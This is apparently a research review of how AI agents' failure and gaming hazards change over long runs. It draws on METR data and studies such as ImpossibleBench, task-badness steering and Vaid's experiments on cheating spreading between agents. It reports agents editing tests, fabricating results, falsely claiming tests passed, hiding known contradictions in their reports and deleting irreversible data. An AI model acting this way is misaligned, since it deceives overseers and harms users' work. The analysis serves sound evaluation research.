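This reasoning still works even if the hazard does not follow a Weibull curve. Zhao proves that the shift must be at least one doubling if the average hazard up to a given length never increases with length. So a shift of less than one doubling is evidence that the hazard rises somewhere, though not necessarily throughout.

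### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the method to both sets of run records that METR has released. The older set covers 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the newer one covers 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. The two sets share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests.

The work is a single-author preprint from November 2026. Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text. Zhao also reports personally checking the proofs and results afterward. Readers can verify the formula for repeated runs by hand, but the reanalysis involves many more choices and is harder to check.

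For each model, Zhao estimated 1/k with a 95% confidence interval. A value of 1 corresponds to a constant hazard, values above 1 to a falling hazard and values below 1 to a rising one. No model's interval lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses. The repeated runs therefore do not support the conclusion that agents' hazards fall during a task, but they do not rule it out, since many intervals are wide.

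The evidence for a rising hazard is stronger but less consistent. The table shows how many frontier models had intervals entirely below 1. Zhao defines frontier models as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes.

| Runs included | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
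| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | No result | 0 of 6 |

METR often starts many runs at about the same time, and a server fault could make all of them fail together. Zhao's method would treat this agreement as a difference between tasks and underestimate 1/k. Using only pairs of runs from different batches removes the problem, but just five of the ten frontier models in the newer release had enough such pairs.

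Some estimates in the older release seem too extreme for accumulated errors alone. For GPT-5, the comparison between batches gave a 1/k of 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54). Taken literally, that means k is about 3.3 and the hazard rises almost fivefold with each doubling of length. In the three-state model of errors that a run can survive, the hazard grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, so k could not exceed 2 if steps increased in proportion to human time. In the newer release, GPT-5's 1/k was 0.45, or a k of 2.2.

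Even the slope of the single-run curve, β, differed between releases. GPT-5's β was 1.11 in the older release, enough by itself to imply a rising hazard in Zhao's model, but only 0.79 in the newer one. Zhao gives no confidence intervals for these slopes.

Results from the newer release also depend on whether the human times were measured or estimated. Using only tasks with measured times moves the estimates of 1/k towards 1, but widens the intervals because fewer tasks remain. Across all eligible models, the median 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with only measured times and 0.98 with only estimated times. Fewer models had enough tasks to be included in the last figure.

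So each group of tasks looks closer to a constant hazard than the two groups combined. This could happen if the mix of measured and estimated times changes with task length. The mix does change in the newer suite, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced, and most of the longest tasks there have only estimated times. Zhao lists a changing mix of tasks and errors in the human times as possible explanations but does not establish either.

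Zhao also reinterprets a result from Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who analysed the same runs in October 2026. Merlet Echavarría found that the single-run horizon was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the horizon at which four runs all succeed. With a constant hazard, it would be four times as long. In Zhao's model, the observed ratio corresponds to a 1/k of 0.61 to 0.63. This value is consistent with a rising hazard but adds little independent support because it comes from the same data.

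### Assumptions about runs and tasks

The method requires runs at the same task to be independent after accounting for the task's difficulty. Comparing batches does not help if the same problem affects every batch, such as a lasting fault in a task's set-up that makes an agent fail on some occasions and not others. For frontier models in the newer release, an extra correlation between runs of 0.26 to 0.65 would be enough to raise an estimate to 1. Zhao found no sign of extra correlation within batches in that data, and put its upper limit at 0.07.

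For the older release, the upper limit was 0.82, above the 0.57 to 0.77 needed to bring the estimates up to 1. The check is also weak, since it detected the problem at most 13% of the time in simulations with an extra correlation of 0.1.

Zhao's model also assumes the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length, whereas Nguyen and Fithian allow the spread of difficulty to change with length. METR built its suite from three collections that cover different ranges of human time, so there is no strong reason to expect a constant mix. Excluding tasks under two minutes made little difference to Zhao's results, with intervals entirely below 1 for all five frontier models in the older release and eight of ten in the newer one. The very short tasks are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but the mix could still vary among longer tasks.

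The estimates also depend on the single-run curve being logistic. When Zhao allowed the curve to take any declining shape, every interval included 1 and was too wide to be very useful.

If the recorded human times vary randomly around the true ones, the errors make 1/k look too large, and the true hazard rises more steeply than the estimates suggest. Using METR's figures for the size of the errors, Zhao's correction lowered the median 1/k for frontier models from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer release and from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older one. But some recorded times may be rough guesses around which the true times vary. Errors of that kind leave 1/k unchanged, so correcting for them would exaggerate the rise in hazard.

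### Whether a long task is a short one continued

Interpreting k as the shape of the hazard inside a run also requires assuming that a task that takes a person 30 minutes behaves like the first 30 minutes of a longer task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It is the most important assumption because METR's data never include the same task at two lengths, so they can't be used to test it.

The assumption that a short task is equivalent to the start of a longer one is hard to accept literally. Identifying a shell script among four files takes a person three seconds, but it does not resemble the first three seconds of rewriting a trading simulator.

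Without the prefix assumption, a k above 1 means only that task difficulty increases faster than the time people need. An eight-hour task may require knowledge or planning that one-hour tasks don't, which would make it more likely to go wrong from the first minute.

Different causes can produce the same success rates. For example, two hypothetical agents both complete 74% of one-hour tasks and 30% of two-hour tasks, so k is 2 for each.

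- Agent A's hazard rises during every run, from zero at the start to 1% per minute after one hour and 2% after two.
- Agent B's hazard stays constant during each run, at 0.5% per minute in one-hour tasks and 1% in two-hour tasks.

Success rates from repeated runs would not distinguish Agent A from Agent B, because both have the same chance of success at each task. Agent A becomes less reliable as it works, whereas longer tasks are harder for Agent B from the start, so they fail at different times. In the first hour of a two-hour task, Agent A fails 26% of the time and Agent B 45%.

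Some evidence favours the explanation that longer tasks are harder throughout. Nguyen and Fithian found that success rates are nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. This is easier to explain if those tasks are similarly difficult than if agents almost never fail in that part of a long run. Khanal and colleagues found that agents more often fail during the first part of longer tasks, which also supports this explanation, although that first part may be long.

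Experiments on self-conditioning and long contexts show that models can become less reliable as they work. Rising hazard within runs may therefore contribute to METR's results, but the success rates do not show how much.

Zhao proposes separating the two explanations by testing agents on nested versions of the same task, in which each longer version begins with the entire shorter one. Many runs at each length would show whether success declines faster than it would under a constant hazard. Inserting errors into some runs would help separate the effects of self-conditioning from those of differences in difficulty and agents' ability to recover. The running-sum task is already nested, since the first 100 turns of a 200-turn run are the same as a 100-turn run. METR's suite has no nested versions of tasks such as rewriting a trading simulator.

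## What a failure hazard can say about fabrication and test-weakening

Nested tasks could show whether agents fail more often as they work, but not whether they become more likely to make up a result or weaken a test. This is because the failure hazard combines honest failures with gaming the scorer catches, and leaves out gaming the scorer misses.

### Competing risks

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when a patient can have more than one kind of event. They call these events competing risks and give each its own hazard. In *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality*, which deals with people with diabetes, the total hazard is the sum of the separate ones. For agent runs in which detected gaming counts as failure, the sum is

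h(t) = f(t) + d · g(t)

where f is the hazard of honest failure, g is the hazard of gaming and d is the share of gaming that the scorer detects. The rest goes into the records as success. If f and g are both 0.5% per step, the recorded failure hazard is 0.5% when the scorer detects no gaming and 1% when it detects all of it, although the agent behaves the same way in both cases.

The shape of the total failure hazard does not determine the shape of its two parts, the hazard of gaming and the hazard of honest failure. Suppose two agents each have a constant total hazard of 1% per step, and the scorer detects all gaming. The first agent has a constant gaming hazard of 0.5%. The second agent's gaming hazard rises from zero to 1% over 100 steps, while its hazard of honest failure falls from 1% to zero. Both agents have the same survival curve and complete about 37% of 100-step runs honestly,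 but only the second becomes more likely to game as a run goes on.

The share of gamed runs can change even when the gaming hazard does not. *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling* notes that a higher hazard of one event leaves fewer cases in which the other can happen first. If honest failure ends a run, an agent with a gaming hazard of 0.1% per step and an honest-failure hazard of 1% would game about 9% of its 1,000-step runs. If a later model had the same gaming hazard but an honest-failure hazard of only 0.1% per step, it would game 43%. The later model would appear much more prone to gaming only because its runs would last longer.

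Dating failures to the decisive error would also make a competing-risks analysis miss any gaming that comes later. In such an analysis, as *Competing risks and the clinical community* describes, a patient who has had either event is no longer at risk. Applied to agents, this would remove a run at its decisive error. But the agent may keep working after that error, and may be especially likely to game a check then. A gaming hazard should therefore cover every run that is still going and has not yet been gamed, including runs that can no longer succeed.

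### One model, three horizons

METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring of cheating attempts can change the estimated horizon. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard rule, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Dropping those runs gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. If each horizon were the half-life of a constant hazard, the hazard per human hour would be 6.1%, 1.0% and less than 0.3%, respectively.

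METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also warned that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

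A hypothetical agent illustrates why the gap can be so large. When it works honestly, its failure hazard is constant and its half-life is one hour, but it games half of the runs that would otherwise fail.

| Task length | Gamed runs count as failures | Gamed runs dropped | Gamed runs count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 91% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 12% | 53% |
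| 50% horizon | 1 hour | 1 hour 35 minutes | None |

When gamed runs count as successes, the success rate never falls to 50%, so there is no 50% horizon. Between 15 minutes and four hours, the last column corresponds to a κ of about 0.73, which would suggest a falling hazard even though the hazard of honest failure is constant. Undetected gaming can therefore make an agent seem to become more reliable on long tasks.

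Dropping gamed runs can bias the measured success rate in either direction. The hypothetical agent games only runs that would have failed, so dropping them makes its honest work look better than it is. If gaming happens at random instead, dropping gamed runs makes honest work look worse. With separate hazards of 1% per step for honest failure and gaming, 13% of 100-step runs succeed honestly, 43% fail honestly and 43% are gamed. Dropping the gamed runs leaves a success rate of 23%, but the agent would have succeeded 37% of the time if it never gamed. The measured rate is lower because a successful run must avoid gaming for all 100 steps to stay in the data, while a run that fails at step 10 must avoid it for only ten.

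For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping the runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

### More steps, more chances

Gaming becomes more common in longer runs even if its hazard is constant. With a gaming hazard g per step, the chance of at least one act in n steps is

1 − (1 − g)^n

If an agent has a constant 0.1% chance per step of fabricating a result or weakening a test, 9.5% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs will contain at least one such act. A higher share of gamed runs among long runs is therefore not evidence that the hazard rises.

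*SpecBench* (2026) is a benchmark for coding agents that measures "reward hacking", or gaming. It reports a gap, in percentage points, intended to expose gaming that validation scores alone do not reveal. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. *SpecBench* attributes the trend mainly to larger tasks having more parts that must work together, which gives agents more opportunities for gaming. That explanation does not require agents to become more likely to exploit any given opportunity later in a run.

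### Runs that get stuck

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which applies ideas from criminology to AI models, observes that research on reward hacking lacks a theory of when and why it happens. The gaming hazard could rise during a run in at least three ways, but all are still hypotheses.

One is that more of the runs still going are stuck. An agent has little reason to edit a test while its work is progressing, but after several honest fixes have failed, editing the test may be the only way it can find to make the test pass. Suppose the gaming hazard is 0.02% per step in a progressing run and 2% in a stuck one. If a share s of live runs is stuck, the average hazard is

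g = (1 − s) · 0.02% + s · 2%

With 5% of runs stuck, the average is 0.12%. With 20% stuck, it is 0.42%, about 20 times the level in progressing runs. As in the three-state model, only the mix of runs changes. The stuck share can grow even if no more runs become stuck, because progressing runs finish and drop out of the average.

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a related internal signal in three open-weight models. Each model wrote short stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that were going well or badly. None of the stories involved gaming. The researchers derived a signal, which they call "task badness", from the difference between the model's average internal activity on the two sets. The signal rose with the number of failed fixes reported in a message to the model, but levelled off after about ten. If gaming follows this signal,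 the hazard in a stuck run should rise over the first ten or so failures and then stop rising.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues then changed the strength of the signal in one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, while it worked on coding tasks with contradictory tests that it could pass only by cheating. On one task, weakening the signal reduced cheating from 97% of runs to 39%. On another, strengthening it raised cheating from 41% to 87%. The model recognized that the tests were impossible in both cases, but a weaker signal made it keep trying honest fixes for longer.

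This is good evidence that the signal can affect cheating, but its natural effect is probably smaller. The changes that worked were about ten times as large as the rise that normally came before cheating. Most of the runs without cheating (73%) also reached the level at which other runs cheated. Weakening the signal even further eliminated cheating on the first task, where the model stopped editing tests, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that a failed test had passed.

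Results were less consistent in the other models. In Gemma-4-31B, changing the signal moved cheating in the expected direction on the impossible coding tasks but had no effect on a business task with ambiguous rules. In GPT-OSS-20B, weakening the signal reduced cheating, but the signal was as high in runs where the model failed honestly as in runs where it cheated. Being stuck may make cheating more likely without determining which runs it happens in.

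Another experiment suggests that difficulty affects cheating more than threats do. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted hidden answers and exploitable bugs in text-based games so that software could detect each exploit. Five models generally exploited them more often as the games became harder. Telling the models they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini cheated less.

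### Earlier gaming in the context

Gaming might also make further gaming more likely, as self-conditioning does with errors. As with errors, this would not raise the hazard of the first act of gaming. Suppose that hazard is 0.1% at every step, and that after the first act the chance of another is 5% at every later step. By step 100, the average rate of gaming across runs has risen from 0.1% to about 0.56% per step, but the share of runs with any gaming is still the 9.5% expected from a constant hazard.

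METR's standard rule cannot reveal this kind of increase, because one detected act makes a run a failure and further acts do not change its score. Researchers would need to record each act separately.

Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row. The models had a memory of earlier games, and the answers were hidden in a file. Each model completed 20 of these ten-game runs. The first hack often came after several games, and a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

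A model may repeat the gaming simply because it has already found the file and no longer has to search for it, which makes cheating easier in the next game. Some runs may also have been more prone to gaming from the start. Roth and colleagues did not alter the models' histories, so their results do not separate these explanations from an influence of past gaming on later choices. The game's instructions did not explicitly forbid reading other files.

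*BenchShield* (2026) found gaming in 314 of 456 agent runs, and 80 of those 314 contained more than one independent episode. If every run had the same constant chance of starting an episode and lasted equally long, about 148 would be expected to contain more than one. But an agent whose first exploit works may have no reason to try another, so the low number does not rule out that earlier gaming influences later gaming.

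### A shrinking budget

A small remaining budget could favour gaming, because an agent may have too few steps or tokens left to finish the work honestly but enough to fake a result. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, found that attempted exploits used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest runs at the same task. However, several exploit attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more, so an agent that is almost out of budget may have too little left for an elaborate exploit but enough to skip a test or invent a number, which takes much less.

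Gaming can save tokens, but the difference in token use doesn't show that agents choose it because they are running short. Roth and colleagues found more hacking in Wordle when they allowed fewer guesses, which is more direct evidence. But they set the limit at the start of each game, and fewer guesses also make the game harder. Hacking also increased when they made other puzzles harder by adding disks or shuffling the tiles more, so difficulty alone may explain the Wordle result.

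Separately, as the context fills, an instruction not to edit the tests could drop out of the context or carry less weight among thousands of later lines. Roth and colleagues found that explicit bans reduced hacking in all five models but did not eliminate it. Losing such a ban halfway through a run might therefore raise the hazard, though their experiments did not test this.

### Reports and tests at the end of a run

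Some gaming comes late in a run because the work it affects comes late. An agent usually writes its report and runs its final tests at the end. If it fabricates a result in 2% of final reports, regardless of what came before, its hazard of fabrication per step is zero until the last step, where it is 2%. The hazard per report is still 2%, and a 1,000-step run is no more likely to end in a fabricated report than a 100-step run.

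In an ordinary run, failed attempts and tokens accumulate as the budget shrinks, and the agent writes its final report when all three are near their extremes. A chart of gaming against step number therefore cannot separate these possible causes. Researchers can test them by changing one feature of a run and holding the rest fixed, because each would produce a different result.

| Explanation | What the gaming hazard depends on | Predicted result |
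|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | Nothing that changes during the run | Gaming is equally likely at step 20 and step 200 |
| Stuck runs | Failed attempts since the last progress | Giving the agent a working fix reduces gaming, even late in a run |
| Earlier gaming | Past acts in the context | Removing them reduces further gaming, while first acts are no more likely late in a run |
| Shrinking budget | Steps or tokens left | Extending the limit halfway through reduces gaming |
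| Work done at the end | Whether the step involves a report or a test | An early report is as likely to contain a fabricated result as a late one |

The stuck-run and earlier-gaming explanations also differ on what should happen after an exploit succeeds. The hazard should fall if the agent gamed the test because it was stuck, since the exploit removes the obstacle, but rise if gaming encourages more gaming. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that Qwen's task-badness signal dropped almost to its level on solvable tasks after the model tampered with a test, whereas models in the Wordle experiment kept cheating. The two results are compatible because editing a test can end the coding task, while each new game of Wordle gives the model another word to guess.

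## When in a run agents fabricate results or weaken tests

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record the step at which an agent first games a check, how many of its attempts had failed by then, and how much of its budget was left. None of the studies below reports the hazard of gaming at each step, and none fully separates the effect of run length from the effect of being stuck. Most count how many runs contain gaming under different conditions, which gives only indirect evidence about timing.

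### Faked success in ordinary runs

In the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled step by step, some agents fabricated results even though nobody had planted an exploit or made the tasks impossible. They wrote placeholder or mock solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, mostly in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check to expose the fabrication.

Rahman and colleagues noticed these cases while sorting the 48 mistakes (0.7% of the total) that fit none of the 88 categories in their scheme. They did not count the cases or record when they happened. Such cases probably happen late in a run, if only because agents usually produce their results then.

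Their audit found 65 unsafe actions, most of which overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. The runs total about 75,600 steps, which averages one unsafe action per 1,160 steps. The count depends on which language model did the judging. Estimates of how many runs passed their check despite an irreversible, destructive action ranged from 3 to 14 across judges.

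Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the context was filling up and the agent deleted files or freed resources to keep going. In one run that was counted as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

A rising hazard is plausible for actions like these, because disk space and context run out only after an agent has used them. However, Rahman and colleagues do not report a per-step rate for each stage of a run. Deleting a directory to free space also differs from gaming because it does not make unfinished work look finished.

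Mistakes in finishing and checking the work appeared only late in failed runs. In the last third, about 6% of mistakes concerned ending the run, such as declaring the task done too early, and about 4% concerned verification. An agent declares a task done when it is about to stop, so that mistake falls in the last third of a run whether the run is short or long. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless describe both kinds of mistake as failures that only a long run produces.

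Only some of these mistakes are gaming. One verification category covers hard-coding or special-casing an output so that a check passes, which is a form of test-weakening. Others cover honest misjudgements, such as relying on too weak a test.

The final step looked correct in 71% of failed software engineering runs and 88% of failed computer-use runs. This does not show that the agents were hiding anything, because they may not have noticed their mistakes.

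### Repeated attempts at impossible tests

Researchers can study gaming more systematically by making honest success impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any run that passed must have cheated. Agents could submit up to ten solutions and saw which tests had failed each time.

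Zhong and colleagues tested models including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 349 tasks from real software projects, with tests that directly contradicted each other. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. They suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after failing to pass honestly.

Yet this increase is small for up to nine extra submissions. If every submission had an independent 33% chance of cheating, 98% of runs would contain a cheat by the tenth. If the two groups of runs are comparable, only about 7% of the runs that would not have cheated with one submission did so when they had more, which is less than 1% per extra submission. At face value, the gaming hazard drops sharply after the first submission.

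As with METR's success rates, though, an average can fall because it mixes different combinations of model and task, some of which may lead to cheating almost every time and others almost never.

Agents also had tools for running code and up to 50 turns, so an agent allowed only one submission could have had many fixes fail before submitting. An agent that knows it can resubmit may submit an honest solution first and cheat later. Zhong and colleagues report cheating per run, not the submission at which it first occurred, so their results can't show whether the hazard is constant or rises during a run.

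A second change to the set-up gives better evidence that being stuck contributes to cheating. Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a human, which ended the run at once. Cheating fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The standard prompt already told agents to stop and identify flawed tests, but the software kept sending them back to work after each failed submission. Letting them end the run may have removed much of the reason to cheat. Part of the drop could also come from shorter runs, because an agent can't cheat after its run ends.

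Models cheated more on the impossible software tasks when the original task was easy, whereas Roth and colleagues found that exploits in text-based games became more common as the games got harder. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a cheating agent needs time to understand a complicated code base. On an easy task, it may reach the contradictory test sooner and have more turns left to get around it. If so, the chance of cheating depends on how long an agent has faced an obstacle it cannot pass, and the difficulty of the whole task is a poor guide to that.

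Incorrect feedback can also lead agents away from correct work. *COBALT* (2026) found considerable gaming by recent models when the feedback in a multi-turn coding task included wrong tests. A model had to stick with a correct program even when it failed those tests. Training on such feedback reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it.

### The turns before a first test edit

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues provide the most precise evidence on timing. They ran Qwen3.6-27B on impossible tasks from ImpossibleBench and compared 48 runs that cheated with 48 that did not. They lined up the cheating runs at the first edit to a test and the other runs at the median turn of that edit.

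In the cheating runs, the task-badness signal rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the total strength of the model's activity in the studied layer over the ten turns before the edit. In the runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The two groups began to separate about five turns before the edit. In 85% of the cheating runs, the signal was stronger in the three turns before the edit than ten to twenty turns earlier.

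A rise before cheating does not show that the gaming hazard rises. The comparison looks back from runs that cheated, so it measures how often a rise preceded cheating, while the hazard depends on how often cheating follows a rise. Most runs without cheating also reached the level at which others cheated. The size of the rise still had some predictive value. In a random pair of one cheating and one non-cheating run, the cheating run would show the larger rise 77% of the time.

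In the message that told a model how many fixes had failed, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also varied the stated duration of the test in seconds. Longer durations had no effect comparable to that of more failures, which suggests that the signal tracks failure and does not simply respond to large numbers. But a duration mentioned in one message is a poor substitute for a long run, in which the context grows and the budget shrinks.

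In the experiments that changed the signal directly, Qwen abandoned honest fixes sooner when the signal was stronger, even though the tasks and submission limits stayed the same. This supports the idea that an agent's estimate of how badly the work is going affects when it cheats, but the signal's natural rise is much smaller than the experimental increase and may matter less.

Agents did not always fail repeatedly before cheating. In the business task with ambiguous rules, a reviewer kept rejecting the agent's report, and the agent could open a file containing a competitor's report. Most of the Gemma-4-31B agents that cheated opened the file after at most one rejection, and the model's reasoning gave little sign that it considered this wrong. An agent that does not regard a shortcut as forbidden has less reason to try other approaches first.

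GPT-OSS-20B showed a different pattern on programming problems that it could solve honestly or by calling a forbidden function that returned the answer. In the runs where it cheated, its signal was high throughout rather than rising before the cheat. In one run, the model did not consider using the function until it had failed 23 times. This is an example of late gaming, but one run cannot show how often it happens.

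Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that an agent becomes more likely to cheat the longer it works on a hard task and keeps failing. They suggest that the same pressure may help explain incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a very difficult cybersecurity evaluation. Their results make a rising chance of cheating plausible for Qwen, but they did not measure that chance at each turn, and in ordinary runs an agent that has failed more often has usually also taken more turns.

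### Failure without a long run

Researchers can separate the effect of failure from that of elapsed time by giving an agent a record of failure at the start. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* tried this with five models on 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the instructions. Some of the 600 runs were set up with pressure from repeated failure or a threat of shutdown. The researchers preregistered their prediction that pressure would increase cheating.

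The effect of failure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This counts against a strong effect of failure alone, but the experiment had little room to detect one because two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Failures described in an agent's instructions may also affect it less than a series of failed fixes it has just tried.

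The three models that cheated in this study recognized the contradiction in their reasoning in 95% of runs, but clearly disclosed it in their final reports in only 27%. The tasks were small, so an agent can omit an important fact from its final report without hours of prior work.

Another set of experiments did find that failure increased cheating, even without a long run. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' submissions. None of the agents cheated when the record was empty, but 14% did when it showed six honest teammates failing.

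The agents had not made those failed attempts themselves, so the number of steps they had taken cannot explain the difference. This is the best evidence that failure can lead to gaming without a long history of work. But the record of six honest failures also gave the agents reason to think that no honest solution would pass. An agent without such a record would have to learn this through its own attempts, which takes time. In an ordinary run, some of the effect of elapsed time may therefore come from what the agent has learned about the test.

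### Earlier cheats in the context

The self-conditioning experiments rewrote a model's history to include wrong answers. Vaid tested gaming in a similar way, by showing agents a cheat presented as their own earlier attempt at the problem. Of 84 agents, 72 (86%) copied it. All 84 copied the same cheat when it was presented as a teammate's work.

These rates are far above those for agents with an empty record, which ranged from 0% to 44% across Vaid's experiments. The range was wide largely because of one sentence telling agents that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated without seeing any earlier cheating. Whether an agent cheats for the first time can therefore depend heavily on how the instructions describe success, regardless of run length.

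Agents cheated more often when the record contained more accepted cheats by teammates, but most of the increase came from the first one. The table shows the share of agents that cheated when the record contained zero, one or three such cheats.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

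The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even with an accepted cheat in view.

A cheat on the same problem also gives the agent a ready-made solution, so an agent that copies it has not necessarily become more willing to cheat. Vaid's better test of willingness gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Some of them had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem and others had not.

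| Who worked on the second problem | After an accepted cheat on the first | After an empty record on the first |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent, in the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| A fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

The 70% figure supports the idea that earlier gaming encourages more of it. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over, which fits the prediction that removing past acts from the context reduces further gaming, but the handover also removed the rest of the conversation. Nearly all agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat themselves, so either the teammate's act or their own could have affected what they did on the second problem.

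If an agent's own cheats worked the same way, the average rate of cheating would rise and then level off over a run of many such problems. Suppose an agent has a 32% chance of cheating on each problem until its first cheat and a 70% chance after that. The average rate would climb from 32% on the first problem to 62% on the fifth and approach 70%, while the hazard of a first cheat would stay at 32%.

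Agents also copied a cheat far more often when the record labelled it as accepted. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But rejected cheats still influenced agents. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Cheating did not always carry over to new problems. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its neighbours' work but not whether it had been accepted. Cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second. Agents may therefore be more likely to cheat again if they learn that an exploit succeeded than if they never learn the result.

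Vaid preregistered the experiments and assigned agents to conditions, so the results are stronger evidence of influence than a simple count of repeated cheats. But the rates are per agent and per problem, all the problems involved code with one faulty test, and no experiment followed a single agent through hundreds of steps.

### Searching for an exploit

Agents may also game a task late in a run because they first have to find an opportunity. In the ten-game Wordle runs, two of the five models never hacked. The other three often played several games before their first hack, a delay that Roth and colleagues interpret as exploration.

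In a separate experiment, agents hacked less when exploits were harder to reach, which supports that reading. An agent could be as willing to cheat in the first game as in the sixth, yet cheat only in the sixth because that is when it finds the file with the answers.

A model's first hack can come late in a run even if the hazard is constant. If a model had a constant 15% chance of a first hack in each game, fewer than half of its runs would contain a hack by the end of the fourth game, and one in five would still have none after the tenth. Roth and colleagues published a curve of when first hacks occurred. It could be used to estimate the hazard per game, but not per step, and it is based on only 20 runs per model.

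In *SWE-Marathon*, 15 of the 20 audited tasks had at least one run with an attempted exploit, though no exploit earned a reward. The timing of a long exploit depends on which step is used to date it. If an attempt takes 30 or 40 steps, dating it to the last step would make gaming look later than dating it to the point where the agent first set out to cheat. The two dates are almost the same when an agent simply edits a test.

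### Measuring a gaming hazard

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, estimated the step-by-step hazard of an agent taking an early reward. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent chose whether to take a small reward and end the game or wait for a larger reward at the end. Taking the small reward broke no rule, so the results are not direct evidence about fabrication or test-weakening.

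The method would suit gaming well, however. Across 84,540 runs with eight models, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted the equation

log(hₜ / (1 − hₜ)) = αₜ + Xβ

where hₜ is the chance of taking the reward at step t, given that the agent has not yet taken it. The term αₜ allows each step to have its own baseline. X describes the conditions, such as whether the agent could see what others had done, and β measures their effects. The event would need to change to the first act of gaming, and X would need to include quantities that vary during a run, such as failed attempts since the last progress and tokens left. If αₜ then stayed flat, the number of steps would have no visible effect beyond those quantities.

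An overall hazard would not be enough, because the reasons agents gave for taking the small reward changed over the run. In the first six steps, they cited impulse or craving in 43% of cases. In the last six, they cited it in 16%, weighing benefits against drawbacks in 42%, and fatigue in 20%. These explanations may not reflect what caused the choice, but they suggest that the same act can have different causes early and late in a run.

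An experiment could separate the effect of run length from the effect of being stuck by giving some agents an impossible test at the start and others the same test after a long stretch of successful work. Every agent would get the same number of attempts and the same remaining budget. If both groups cheated equally often after each failed attempt, the length of the earlier work would have little effect on cheating. If the second group cheated more, the hazard would rise with length even when agents were equally stuck.

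## How the hazard's shape bears on checking, resetting and splitting long runs

If an agent becomes less reliable the longer it works, handing the task to a fresh copy partway through should help. If its hazard is constant, the handoff gains nothing, because the copy is as likely to fail as the original. If the hazard falls, the handoff does harm, because each new copy has to get through the riskiest early steps again.

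### What splitting does to survival

The Weibull curve gives the size of the effect. Over a run of length T, the hazard adds up to (T/s)^k, and the share of runs that survive is exp(−(T/s)^k). If an operator splits the run into n equal segments and each one starts fresh, the total becomes

n · (T/(ns))^k = n^(1−k) · (T/s)^k

Splitting therefore multiplies the cumulative hazard by n^(1−k). The table applies this to a run with a 50% chance of surviving.

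| Within-run shape k | One run | Four fresh segments | Four segments, each handover 5% likely to ruin the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (falling hazard) | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| 1 (constant) | 50% | 50% | 43% |
| 2 (rising) | 50% | 84% | 72% |

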